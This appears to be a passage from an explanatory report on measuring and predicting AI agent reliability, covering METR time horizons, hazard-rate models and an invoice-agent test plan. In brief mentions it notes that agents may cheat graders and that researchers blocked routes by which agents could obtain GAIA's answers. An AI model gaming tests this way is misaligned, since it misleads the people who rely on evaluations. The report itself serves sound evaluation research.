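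The definition of a step matters most in the data from Khanal and colleagues. Their factor of four between short and long tasks fits software fairly well, since a short software task typically takes 4 to 6 steps and a long one 15 to 25. But a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, hardly more than the 3 to 5 for a short one. On average, agents completed 0.90 of the work on short software tasks and 0.44 on very long ones, but for document tasks the share fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A prediction that assumes long tasks of both kinds have four times as many steps as short ones will be too low for documents, regardless of how errors depend on each other.

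The product rule should work best when longer tasks just add more steps of the same kind and each step starts afresh. Meyerson and colleagues came close to this in their Towers of Hanoi experiments, where each call to the model contained only what it needed for one move. The error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, although each added disk doubles the length of the solution. In Mittal's tasks, by contrast, the history grew as the agent worked. Shortening that history made success rates fall faster as tasks got longer, possibly because it removed the agent's record of its earlier reasoning. A short context therefore helps only if it contains everything the next step needs.

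The models differ too. Mittal tested older ones, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and 21% of all runs contained output that the software could not read as a valid action, a problem that became more common as tasks grew longer. Most models in APIFlow-Bench are newer and passed about nine in ten subtasks or more. The steep fall in Mittal's results may therefore be weak evidence about current agents, and nobody appears to have repeated the hidden-link test with them.

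Some tasks give an agent more chances to recover than others. In APIFlow-Bench, the agent can always find out what it has to do from the service's documentation or a truthful error message, so a failed request often leads to a better one. Among Mittal's three tasks without tools, success fell fastest with length in text editing, where one wrong edit spoils everything after it, and slowest in tracking one variable among distractions. The same models did all three tasks, so a correction to the product rule that fits a model on one kind of work may not fit the same model on another.

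## What does the fall of success with human task time show?

Few long jobs divide into subtasks that a tester can grade separately, so testers often cannot check the product rule directly. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Agents succeed less often as this time grows. An analyst could predict success on long tasks from success on short ones if the shape of this decline showed whether an agent's hazard is constant, rising or falling during a task. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about what the shape shows.

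### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a typical task gets about four human attempts. METR had no valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks it used until mid-2026, and relied on an expert's estimate for each of those.

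The agent then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Software grades the runs, and people review any in which the agent may have cheated the grader. METR fits a curve to the results that is logistic in the logarithm of human time:

S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

S(t) is the success rate on tasks that take a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the task length at which S(t) is 80%.

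A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task must be one coherent piece of work, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent with a ten-hour horizon can't necessarily process sixty ten-minute invoices in a row without an error. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An employee who does the job every week might need much less.

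### Tasks as long as a working week

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year.

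Earlier horizons were much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. The interval is wide because the best models had solved most of the tasks and few very long ones remained. METR labelled measurements above 16 hours as unreliable for that set of tasks.

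Longer tasks address that problem, but they are also the tasks for which METR most often has to estimate the human time. The full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks require judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to work whose results are easy to check.

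Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

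### A constant chance of failure per minute

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest explanation of METR's curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, where a minute means the amount a person would do in that time. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by h:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

This is the product rule with each minute of human work treated as a step. GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes, which gives an error rate of about 0.5% per minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's success rate.

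The 50% horizon then determines all the others. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times as long, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. The table compares the 80% prediction with METR's figures for three models from 2025. Ord gives the horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists those for the other two.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard is constant | 80% horizon from METR |
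|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

Ord considered the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the margin of error. But all three models fall short of the prediction, GPT-5 by almost half. Given how well these agents did on long tasks, they failed more often on short ones than they would have under a constant hazard.

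The people METR timed deviated in the same way. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. They completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, but added that the figures combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

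### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which allow the hazard to change during a task:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

The hazard is constant if the shape κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. GPT-5's two horizons imply a κ of 0.67. For people, a κ of 0.37 gives a success rate of 22% at 12 hours, in line with METR's data.

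In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February, Ord accepted the result and concluded that agents probably do not have a half-life. Ord was persuaded because the Weibull shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, because a Weibull curve has an extra parameter.

The choice of curve matters most for very reliable performance, which is usually the focus of an HRA. The next table extends GPT-5's results with each of the three curves. The Weibull and logistic curves pass through both of GPT-5's published horizons, while the constant-hazard curve can match only the 50% horizon.

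| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.67 | 25 minutes | 14 seconds | 20% |
| Logistic, β = 0.81 | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 26% |

The gap can be much wider when researchers fit the curves to all the data instead of two points. Ord reports that the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is a twentieth of the one from the logistic curve, although the two curves fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. An analyst therefore can't use these curves to tell whether an agent is 99% reliable on ten-minute jobs.

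### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A falling hazard in METR's data does not necessarily mean that the hazard falls within any individual task. Ord noted in a footnote to the 2025 paper that averaging over tasks of different difficulty could also make the hazard appear to fall.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, whatever their length. The agent has a constant 10% chance of failing in each hour's worth of an easy task and a constant 60% chance in each hour's worth of a hard one.

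| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 16% | 48.5% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 6% | 40% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 3% | 34% | 14% |

The last column shows the hourly failure rate that a researcher who saw only the average success rates would calculate by comparing each one with the one above it. This apparent failure rate falls from 35% to 14% per hour because the agent fails almost all of the longer hard tasks. Nearly all its successes at four hours are therefore on easy tasks, where its failure rate is 10% per hour.

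The average hazard across tasks can even fall when the hazard rises within every task. Suppose the hourly failure rate climbs from 2% to 3%, 4% and 5% during an easy task, and from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90% during a hard one. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the combined failure rate still falls, from 31% in the first hour to 22%, 13% and 7% in the next three.

Zhao proves a general version of this result. The proof gives each task a frailty, an unobserved difficulty that multiplies the task's hazard by the same factor in every run. If the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve with shape k, and frailty has the same distribution at every task length, then METR's logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any k of at least β. GPT-5's slope of 0.81 in the table could therefore come from tasks whose hazard falls slightly (k = 0.9), stays constant (k = 1) or rises steeply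 (k = 3). Hamilton's Weibull fits have the same limitation, so a fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6.

The curve can settle whether the hazard within tasks rises or falls only if its slope, β, is above 1, which means that the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. In Zhao's model, the hazard must then be rising. The evidence from the slope is fragile, because GPT-5's published horizons imply a slope below 1, while Zhao's fit to METR's older data gives 1.11. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, after publishing GPT-5's horizons, which may explain part of the difference.

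### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on every task, and the repeated runs give information that the average success rate does not. If some tasks are easy and others hard, an agent will tend to succeed at the same tasks every time.

In Zhao's model, a task with frailty Z succeeds with probability exp[−Z × (t/s)^k], where s is a constant that sets the time scale. The probability that two runs both succeed is the square of this, exp[−2Z × (t/s)^k]. Making the task 2^(1/k) times as long would have exactly the same effect on a single run. This holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks:

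pass^2 at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t).

If the hazard is constant, k is 1, and completing a task twice is as hard as completing one task that is twice as long. In the example with constant failure rates, the agent completes a one-hour task twice in a row with probability (0.9² + 0.4²)/2 = 48.5%, which is also its success rate on two-hour tasks. In the version with rising failure rates, pass^2 for one-hour tasks is 56.0%, but the success rate on two-hour tasks is 53.5%, because the second hour is harder than the first.

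If the hazard were constant, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row would be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, in which this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4 on average. In Zhao's model, that ratio corresponds to a shape of about 1.6.

Zhao applied the method to both public releases of METR's data, which cover models up to the spring of 2026. In more than 600 combinations of model and method of analysis, the 95% interval never lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. For models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, it often lay entirely on the side of a rising one:

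| Data included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Runs from the same batch started at about the same time, so a temporary software fault might make them fail together. Pairs from different batches avoid this problem, but few models in the newer release have enough such pairs. The last row is more worrying. When the analysis leaves out tasks whose human times were estimated, the evidence for a rising hazard disappears from the newer release, and Zhao could not determine why.

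The results refute the claim that METR's data show a falling hazard within tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that the hazard rises. They also depend on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that METR's logistic curve has the right form, that separate runs are independent, and that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones.

### Harder at the end, or harder throughout?

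Reading these results as a rising hazard also requires assuming that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a whole one-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Zhao's experiments with chains of sums showed that this can be false, because models made more errors on the same early steps when the chain was longer.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 64% of two-hour tasks, and that all tasks of the same length are equally difficult. The probability of completing two one-hour tasks in a row is 81%, which is higher than 64%, so the method indicates a rising hazard. The 64% could come from a 10% chance of failure in the first hour of a two-hour task and a 29% chance in the second, if the agent gets that far. But it could also come from a 20% chance of failure in each hour, because two-hour tasks are harder from the start.

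Zhao proves that no analysis of final results can tell these two explanations apart, however many runs it includes, but a checkpoint after the first hour's worth of work can. At that checkpoint, 90% of runs of the two-hour task will still be correct if the hazard rises during the task, compared with 80% if the whole task is harder.

The distinction changes the estimated shape as well as its meaning. In one of Zhao's experiments, the estimated shape was 5.2 based on the final results of short and long chains, but 3.6 based on checkpoints within the long chains. The hazard did rise during a chain, but by less than the final results indicated.

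Testers can check the prefix assumption by randomly assigning comparable tasks to two lengths, so they don't need to run the same task at both. Zhao split the chains from two experiments in this way 200 times. The test detected the difference in every split of one experiment and in 76% of the splits of the other. METR's tasks have no such checkpoints, and nobody knows whether the first hour of its eight-hour tasks resembles its one-hour tasks.

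The two explanations call for different remedies. If the agent gets worse as it works, starting each part of a job in a fresh context should help. If long tasks are harder throughout because they involve larger codebases or longer records, a fresh context won't help unless each part also needs less material.

### Twice the time is not twice the difficulty

Zhao's analysis and the earlier ones assume that success falls smoothly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. They estimated how difficult each task was for the systems as a group, then fitted a flexible curve relating this difficulty to human time.

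Difficulty hardly changed as human task time rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted held-out results better than METR's method on all 12 of their measures. The improvement in prediction came largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new horizon estimates for some of these systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

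A flat stretch like this is a problem for any theory of hazard per minute. If a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one, the extra 28 minutes seem to carry almost no risk. More likely, the tasks differ in kind. A person might spend 25 minutes reading documentation that an agent takes in at once, while a 2-minute task might depend on a skill the agent lacks.

A month before METR's November update, when the longest tasks took people about 30 hours, Nguyen and Fithian warned that the relation between time and difficulty might flatten or steepen again for longer tasks. A horizon that doubles from one working week to two might therefore be a large improvement or a small one.

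### From benchmark tasks to a company's own work

METR's tasks are well specified and software can grade them, but most office work has neither advantage. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

In late 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on AI models' time horizons, or how long a task the models can handle, in the companies' internal work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these with the horizons expected for the same models on METR's tasks, estimated from their scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the expected horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

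These ratios compare real work with an extrapolation, because METR had not measured the models itself. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's in ways other than messiness, since staff choose which jobs to give an AI system and may judge the results more strictly or leniently than an automatic test would. Still, errors in the human times alone would not easily explain a gap this large, because ErnestScribbler's largest correction was a factor of 2.3.

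How much a 33-fold gap in time horizon lowers the success rate on a given task depends on the shape of the success curve. If an agent completes 80% of benchmark tasks of a certain length, and the internal curve has the same shape as the benchmark curve, the agent would complete about 16% of internal tasks of that length with a Weibull shape of 0.6, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 with a constant hazard. An analyst should therefore measure success on the company's own tasks instead of estimating it from a benchmark horizon.

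### An average over tasks or the chance for one

METR's curve gives the average success rate over many tasks that take people the same time, but an HRA needs the failure probability of a single task, such as processing a particular company's invoices. That task's success rate can be far from the average. In METR's results for tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

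Suppose its success rate on each of the mixed tasks is 50%. The average over all three groups is then also 50%, but a single trial changes the estimate for a particular task a great deal. If the first run succeeds, the probability that a second will succeed is

(1/3 × 1² + 1/3 × 0.5²) / 0.5 ≈ 83%.

If the first run fails, the probability is 17%. The analyst therefore learns more from one run of the actual task than from the whole curve.

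The same grouping also affects how likely an agent is to succeed every time it repeats a task. GPT-5's average pass^8 on these tasks would be about a third, compared with 0.4% for an agent with an independent 50% chance on every task. Nguyen and Fithian found similar consistency across METR's data. All of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if success depended only on the agent and how long the task takes a human.

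Giving each task its own difficulty explains much of this consistency, but Nguyen and Fithian still had to allow for further correlation between one agent's runs of the same task. Some tasks suit one agent better than another, so an analyst can't simply take a task's difficulty from an older model's results. Differences between tasks can also change the published horizons. Zhao cites work by Moss in which the 80% horizon for a typical task and the 80% horizon for the average over tasks differ by about a factor of ten.

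An analyst can learn little about a single job from the curve. In the invoice example, if a person takes ten minutes to process an invoice, GPT-5's logistic curve gives a success rate of 89%, while ten steps with an assumed error rate of 2% each give 81.7%. But ten minutes falls in the range where human time hardly predicts difficulty, and METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The curve also doesn't identify which step is likely to fail or show how the success rate would change with longer supplier records.

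A company that gives an agent hundreds of different software tasks, once each, can use the average success rates on the curve to estimate how many will succeed, provided its tasks resemble METR's. If it instead gives the agent the same task hundreds of times, the agent could nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, and either result is compatible with the same point on the curve.

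## How would one make and test an estimate for a real agent workflow?

No standard method exists for estimating how often an agent will fail at a company's workflow. The seven stages below combine THERP and its successors with the experiments on agents, and nobody appears to have tested the combination as a whole.

1. Define success and the consequences of each kind of failure.
2. List the steps from recorded runs.
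3. Measure each step's error rate inside complete runs.
4. Vary the conditions in a factorial experiment.
5. Estimate dependence from repeated runs and checkpoints.
6. Measure recovery by inserting errors.
7. Report a range.

### Defining success and listing the steps

A strict definition of success is safest. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) counts an episode as a success only if the agent carries out every eligible step exactly once and does nothing that the user cancelled or never requested. For the invoice agent, success would mean scheduling the right payment once and changing no unrelated record.

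Failures need separate categories, because most do little harm and a few are catastrophic, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out. An expense recorded in the wrong account takes minutes to correct, but a company may never recover a payment to a fraudster. An agent that stops and asks a person hasn't finished the job, but it has failed safely. The company should decide what failure rate it can accept in each category before it sees any results, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends.

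The tester lists the steps by running the agent on several dozen varied invoices, reading the logs and grouping the actions by their results. The error rates should come from fresh runs, because a list based on one set of runs will fit that set too well. Each checkpoint has to compare the result with a known answer rather than rely on visible symptoms. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites 1,794 annotated runs of coding agents in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

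### Measuring error rates under different conditions

Suppose the tester measures the step error rates during complete runs and gets 6% each for comparing quantities and prices (step 6) and looking for duplicates (step 7), and 2% for each of the other eight steps.

A factorial experiment can show which conditions raise these rates. The tester tries every combination of conditions instead of changing one at a time. For example, the tester could use few or many invoice lines, a short or long supplier history, and brief or detailed instructions, which makes eight combinations. *EO-Agents* (2026) used this design on a team of three agents that generates research hypotheses. It assigned either a GPT or a Claude model to each role to see how much each choice affected the quality scores.

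To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a step's error rate from 2% to 6%, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 370 runs with the condition and 370 without it. Every run in a factorial experiment counts towards all three comparisons, so about 740 runs are enough, compared with about 1,480 if the tester changed one condition at a time. The factorial design also shows whether two effects multiply, add or overlap, although detecting an interaction as large as one of the main effects takes about four times as many runs.

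If the tester uses the same invoices in every combination of conditions, as *TraceBench* (2026) does with its test samples, a batch of hard invoices can't be mistaken for the effect of a condition. The tester also has to record everything else that could change the result. *HEPTABench* (2026) lists the exact model version, its reasoning and sampling settings, the software that controls the agent, and the provider.

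### Estimating dependence and recovery

To estimate dependence, the tester lets runs continue after their first error. Suppose the agent picks the wrong supplier record at step 2 in 20 of 1,000 runs. It then makes an error with the bank details at step 3 in 10 of those 20 runs, and in 20 of the other 980. The error rate at step 3 is 50% after an error and 2% after a success, which gives a dependence weight of

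(0.50 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.49,

close to THERP's high level. But with only 20 errors at step 2, the 95% interval for the 50% runs from 27% to 73%, and the weight could be anything from about 0.26 to 0.72.

The weight also doesn't show why the errors cluster. Running the same invoices repeatedly can show whether difficult invoices lead to both errors. To find out whether the first error causes the second, the tester can restart runs just before step 3, half with the right supplier record and half with the wrong one. The results matter when the analyst applies the rates to another task or adds a checker, but they don't change the estimate for this task, because the 2% already comes from runs that were correct up to step 3.

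*When to Intervene?* (2026) separates the step where an agent makes an error from the steps where it notices and repairs it. In one of its examples, a web agent selects the browser's address bar instead of the field for the departure city, notices two steps later, and reopens the airline's site three steps after that. Small models seldom recover from their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps on tests of tool use, as judged by a stronger model.

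The invoice agent makes about 0.28 errors per invoice, so collecting 100 natural errors would take about 360 invoices. To get errors faster, the tester can pause a run at a checkpoint, replace the correct result with a wrong one in both the transcript and a test copy of the company's records, and let the run continue. About 370 inserted errors are enough to estimate a miss rate of 60% to within five percentage points. The wrong values should resemble the agent's own past mistakes, because absurd ones would be too easy to catch. The tester should also let some runs continue unaltered to measure false alarms.

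### The invoice estimate and its range

Suppose the checker misses 60% of the agent's errors, the agent repairs every error the checker catches, and there are no false alarms. The estimated success rate is

(1 − 0.06 × 0.60)² × (1 − 0.02 × 0.60)^8 ≈ 0.844.

The next table shows how this changes if all the agent's error rates are wrong in the same direction, with the checker's miss rate fixed at 60%.

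| Size of the mistake in the error rates | Success if the true rates are higher | Success if the true rates are lower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Factor of 3 | 59% | 95% |
| Factor of 10 | 15% | 98% |

HRA practitioners' estimates for people were within a factor of 10 of the true value in 72% of cases. An estimate that uncertain would hardly help the company decide whether to use the agent, so the rates have to come from measurements.

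The worst case is when the estimated error rates are all wrong in the same direction. If each rate had an error factor of 3, as in THERP, and the mistakes were unrelated, the 90% interval for the success probability would be roughly 72% to 88%. Its middle is about 81% instead of 84% because, under a lognormal distribution, a true error rate can exceed its estimate by more than it can fall below it.

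The success rate also depends on the checker's miss rate. With the measured error rates, the success rate would be 94.5% if the checker missed 20% of errors and 75.2% if it missed all of them. One can use the same calculation to compare possible improvements. Halving the agent's error rate at steps 6 and 7 would raise the success rate from 84.4% to 87.6%, while halving the checker's miss rate would raise it to 91.9%.

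### How many runs are enough?

An agent that completes n independent test runs without failing may still have a failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from setting the probability of n runs without a failure, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and solving for the failure rate p. The result is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 runs, the limit is 1%. One failure in those 300 runs would raise it to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%.

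Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that autonomous agents in high-stakes work need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop being a problem. Showing directly that an agent meets such a target would take 3,000 to 300,000 runs without a failure.

These runs must also be independent samples of the work. An agent that processes the same invoice correctly 3,000 times has shown only that it can process that invoice. If a tester runs each of T tasks K times, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task, the runs are worth about

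T × K / [1 + (K − 1) × ρ]

independent ones when estimating the average success rate. In the simplified version of GPT-5's results on METR's tasks, where the agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third and succeeds half the time on the rest, ρ is 2/3. Eight runs of each of 100 tasks are then worth about 141 independent runs instead of 800. Even with unlimited repeats, the 100 tasks would be worth only 150. Repeated runs are useful for measuring consistency, but new invoices reveal more about the average.

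### Allowing for the mix of tasks

A company's invoices also come in different types, and its test set may contain them in the wrong proportions. Software engineers call the mix of tasks a system receives in actual use the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) present a method called HIP-LLM in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. It defines reliability as the probability that the next n tasks, drawn at random from the operational profile, all succeed. This differs from pass^k, which repeats the same task.

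In their data, GPT-4o answered about 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another. Its success rate would be about 87% if 90% of a user's questions resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, and about 59% if those proportions were reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the mix would hardly matter. A company can estimate its own mix of tasks by sorting logged tasks into types, counting them and updating the counts regularly.

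HIP-LLM is hierarchical because it groups related types of task and lets each type's estimate draw on the others in its group. Suppose the success rates of similar invoice types average μ, and ν measures how closely they cluster around this average. If the agent succeeds in C of N runs on one type, the estimate for that type, given μ and ν, is

(C + μ × ν)/(N + ν).

With μ = 85% and ν = 50, the estimated success rate is 81% for an agent that succeeds in 6 of 10 runs. It is 61% for an agent that succeeds in 600 of 1,000, because the larger sample outweighs the comparison with other types. The full model also uses the results to update its estimates of μ and ν.

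Analysts often have vague prior beliefs about such quantities, so HIP-LLM accepts ranges for them and returns a range. In the simplified formula, letting ν range from 10 to 100 gives 73% to 83% after 10 runs, but 60% to 62% after 1,000.

HIP-LLM's extra complexity did not clearly improve accuracy in the method's own tests. In a simulation with limited data, the correct profile and a true success rate of 58.6%, its central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, while a much simpler model that treated each type separately gave 57.8%. HIP-LLM's main advantage is that it shows how much the estimate depends on the analyst's assumptions.

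The simpler model also shows how little a clean record guarantees. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, an agent that has succeeded n times without a failure will succeed in all of the next m runs with probability

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 1,000 invoices without an error, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only about 50%.

HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts afresh, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that the steps of an agent's workflow do not. They suggest treating a whole session as one trial. An analyst can't apply the method to the ten individual steps, then, but can apply it to complete invoices if the agent keeps no memory between them.

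### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, first released in February 2026, measures how agents fail as well as how often. It divides its four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Five runs of each task |
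| Robustness | Tool faults, changes in data formats and tools, rephrased instructions | Success with the change divided by ordinary success, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Agent's stated confidence compared with its results |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | A language model judged each run |

An agent is well calibrated if its reported confidence matches its success rate, for example if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the probability that the agent reported higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure.

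The final version covers 15 models on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Most agents handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Calibration improved noticeably, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

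Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Since the first version, the researchers have also corrected their formula for outcome consistency, which had given a score of zero to every task with mixed results. A task with success rate p now scores (2p − 1)², so four successes in five runs score 0.36. They also blocked three ways agents could obtain GAIA's answers or identify the test, including through a file that contained the answer to the agent's current task.

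Several of these metrics can supply inputs to an HRA. The tracker's top-ranked agent has an accuracy of 74.6% and an outcome consistency of 0.83. After a correction for having only five runs per task, these figures imply that two runs of the same task both fail about 20% of the time. The rate would be 6.5% if failures were independent, so a second copy of that agent would be a poor safeguard.

The robustness scores can serve as performance shaping factors. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scored 0.90 for robustness to rephrased instructions, so rephrasing lowered its success rate to roughly 72% and raised its error rate by a factor of about 1.4. Its discrimination was only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, so its confidence would be a poor guide to which invoices need rechecking.

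According to the paper, the classical definition of reliability may not yet apply to agents in general, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will face, or what conditions it will work under. A company assessing one workflow can settle all three. But it can't use the paper's scores, because they come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and the τ-bench scores cover only 26 tasks.

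### A fair test against simpler predictions

To test the procedure, an analyst has to predict results that nobody has seen. Suppose the company wants the agent to process three invoices in one run. The product rule and Ord's half-life curve both predict a success rate of 0.844³, or 60%, because the longer job has three times as many steps and takes a person three times as long. But if the HRA analyst has found that a longer context doubles the error rates for the second and third invoices, the estimated success rates for the three invoices are 84.4%, 70.9% and 70.9%. The predicted success rate for the whole run is then 42%.

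The analyst should file the prediction with an outside registry before anyone runs the longer job. That job needs the same model and tools, and a grader that checks every step. About 60 runs, each with different invoices, would be enough to distinguish 42% from 60%.

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the average of

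(predicted probability − result)²,

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower scores are better. If the true success rate were 45%, the HRA prediction would score about 0.248 on average and the other two about 0.270. The difference looks small because a perfect prediction would still score 0.2475. For rare failures, a logarithmic score is more suitable, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes a predicted failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

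A convincing test of the method needs dozens of workflows of different kinds and lengths, because one success would be weak evidence. At least two teams should analyse each workflow separately, because analysts have disagreed so much about human tasks.

The most demanding comparison is with simply running the whole task a few times. If the true success rate is p, the share of successes in m independent runs has an expected squared error of

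p × (1 − p)/m.

At a success rate of 75%, an HRA estimate that is typically off by 10 percentage points is about as accurate as an estimate from 19 runs of the whole task. If it is typically off by 5 points, it is about as accurate as an estimate from 75 runs. For a fair comparison, the analyst's measurements and the trial runs should cost the same.

### When to run the whole task instead

The company in the example probably doesn't need an HRA to estimate its agent's success rate. It can measure the rate to within 2.5 percentage points by replaying about 800 past invoices, for which the right answers are known, in a test copy of its system where payments do no harm.

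Rare failures are harder to measure in this way. Suppose 0.1% of invoices match a false supplier record, the agent accepts the false record 30% of the time, and the checker misses 60% of those errors. The company then pays a fraudster on

0.001 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.018%

of invoices, or about 1 in 5,600. Seeing ten such payments would take about 56,000 ordinary runs. If the tester plants false records instead, about 1,230 runs are enough to estimate both the 30% and the 60% to within five percentage points. The 0.1% still has to come from the company's own history.

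Some workflows are impractical to run repeatedly because each run uses scarce laboratory time or weeks of computing. In others, a failure would do permanent damage, such as deleting the only copy of a database, and a simulation may leave out the conditions that cause the failure. When a company is still designing the workflow, there is nothing to run. An analyst can then measure the failure rates of similar steps in existing tasks and combine them, but can't check the combined estimate against the real workflow until it exists.
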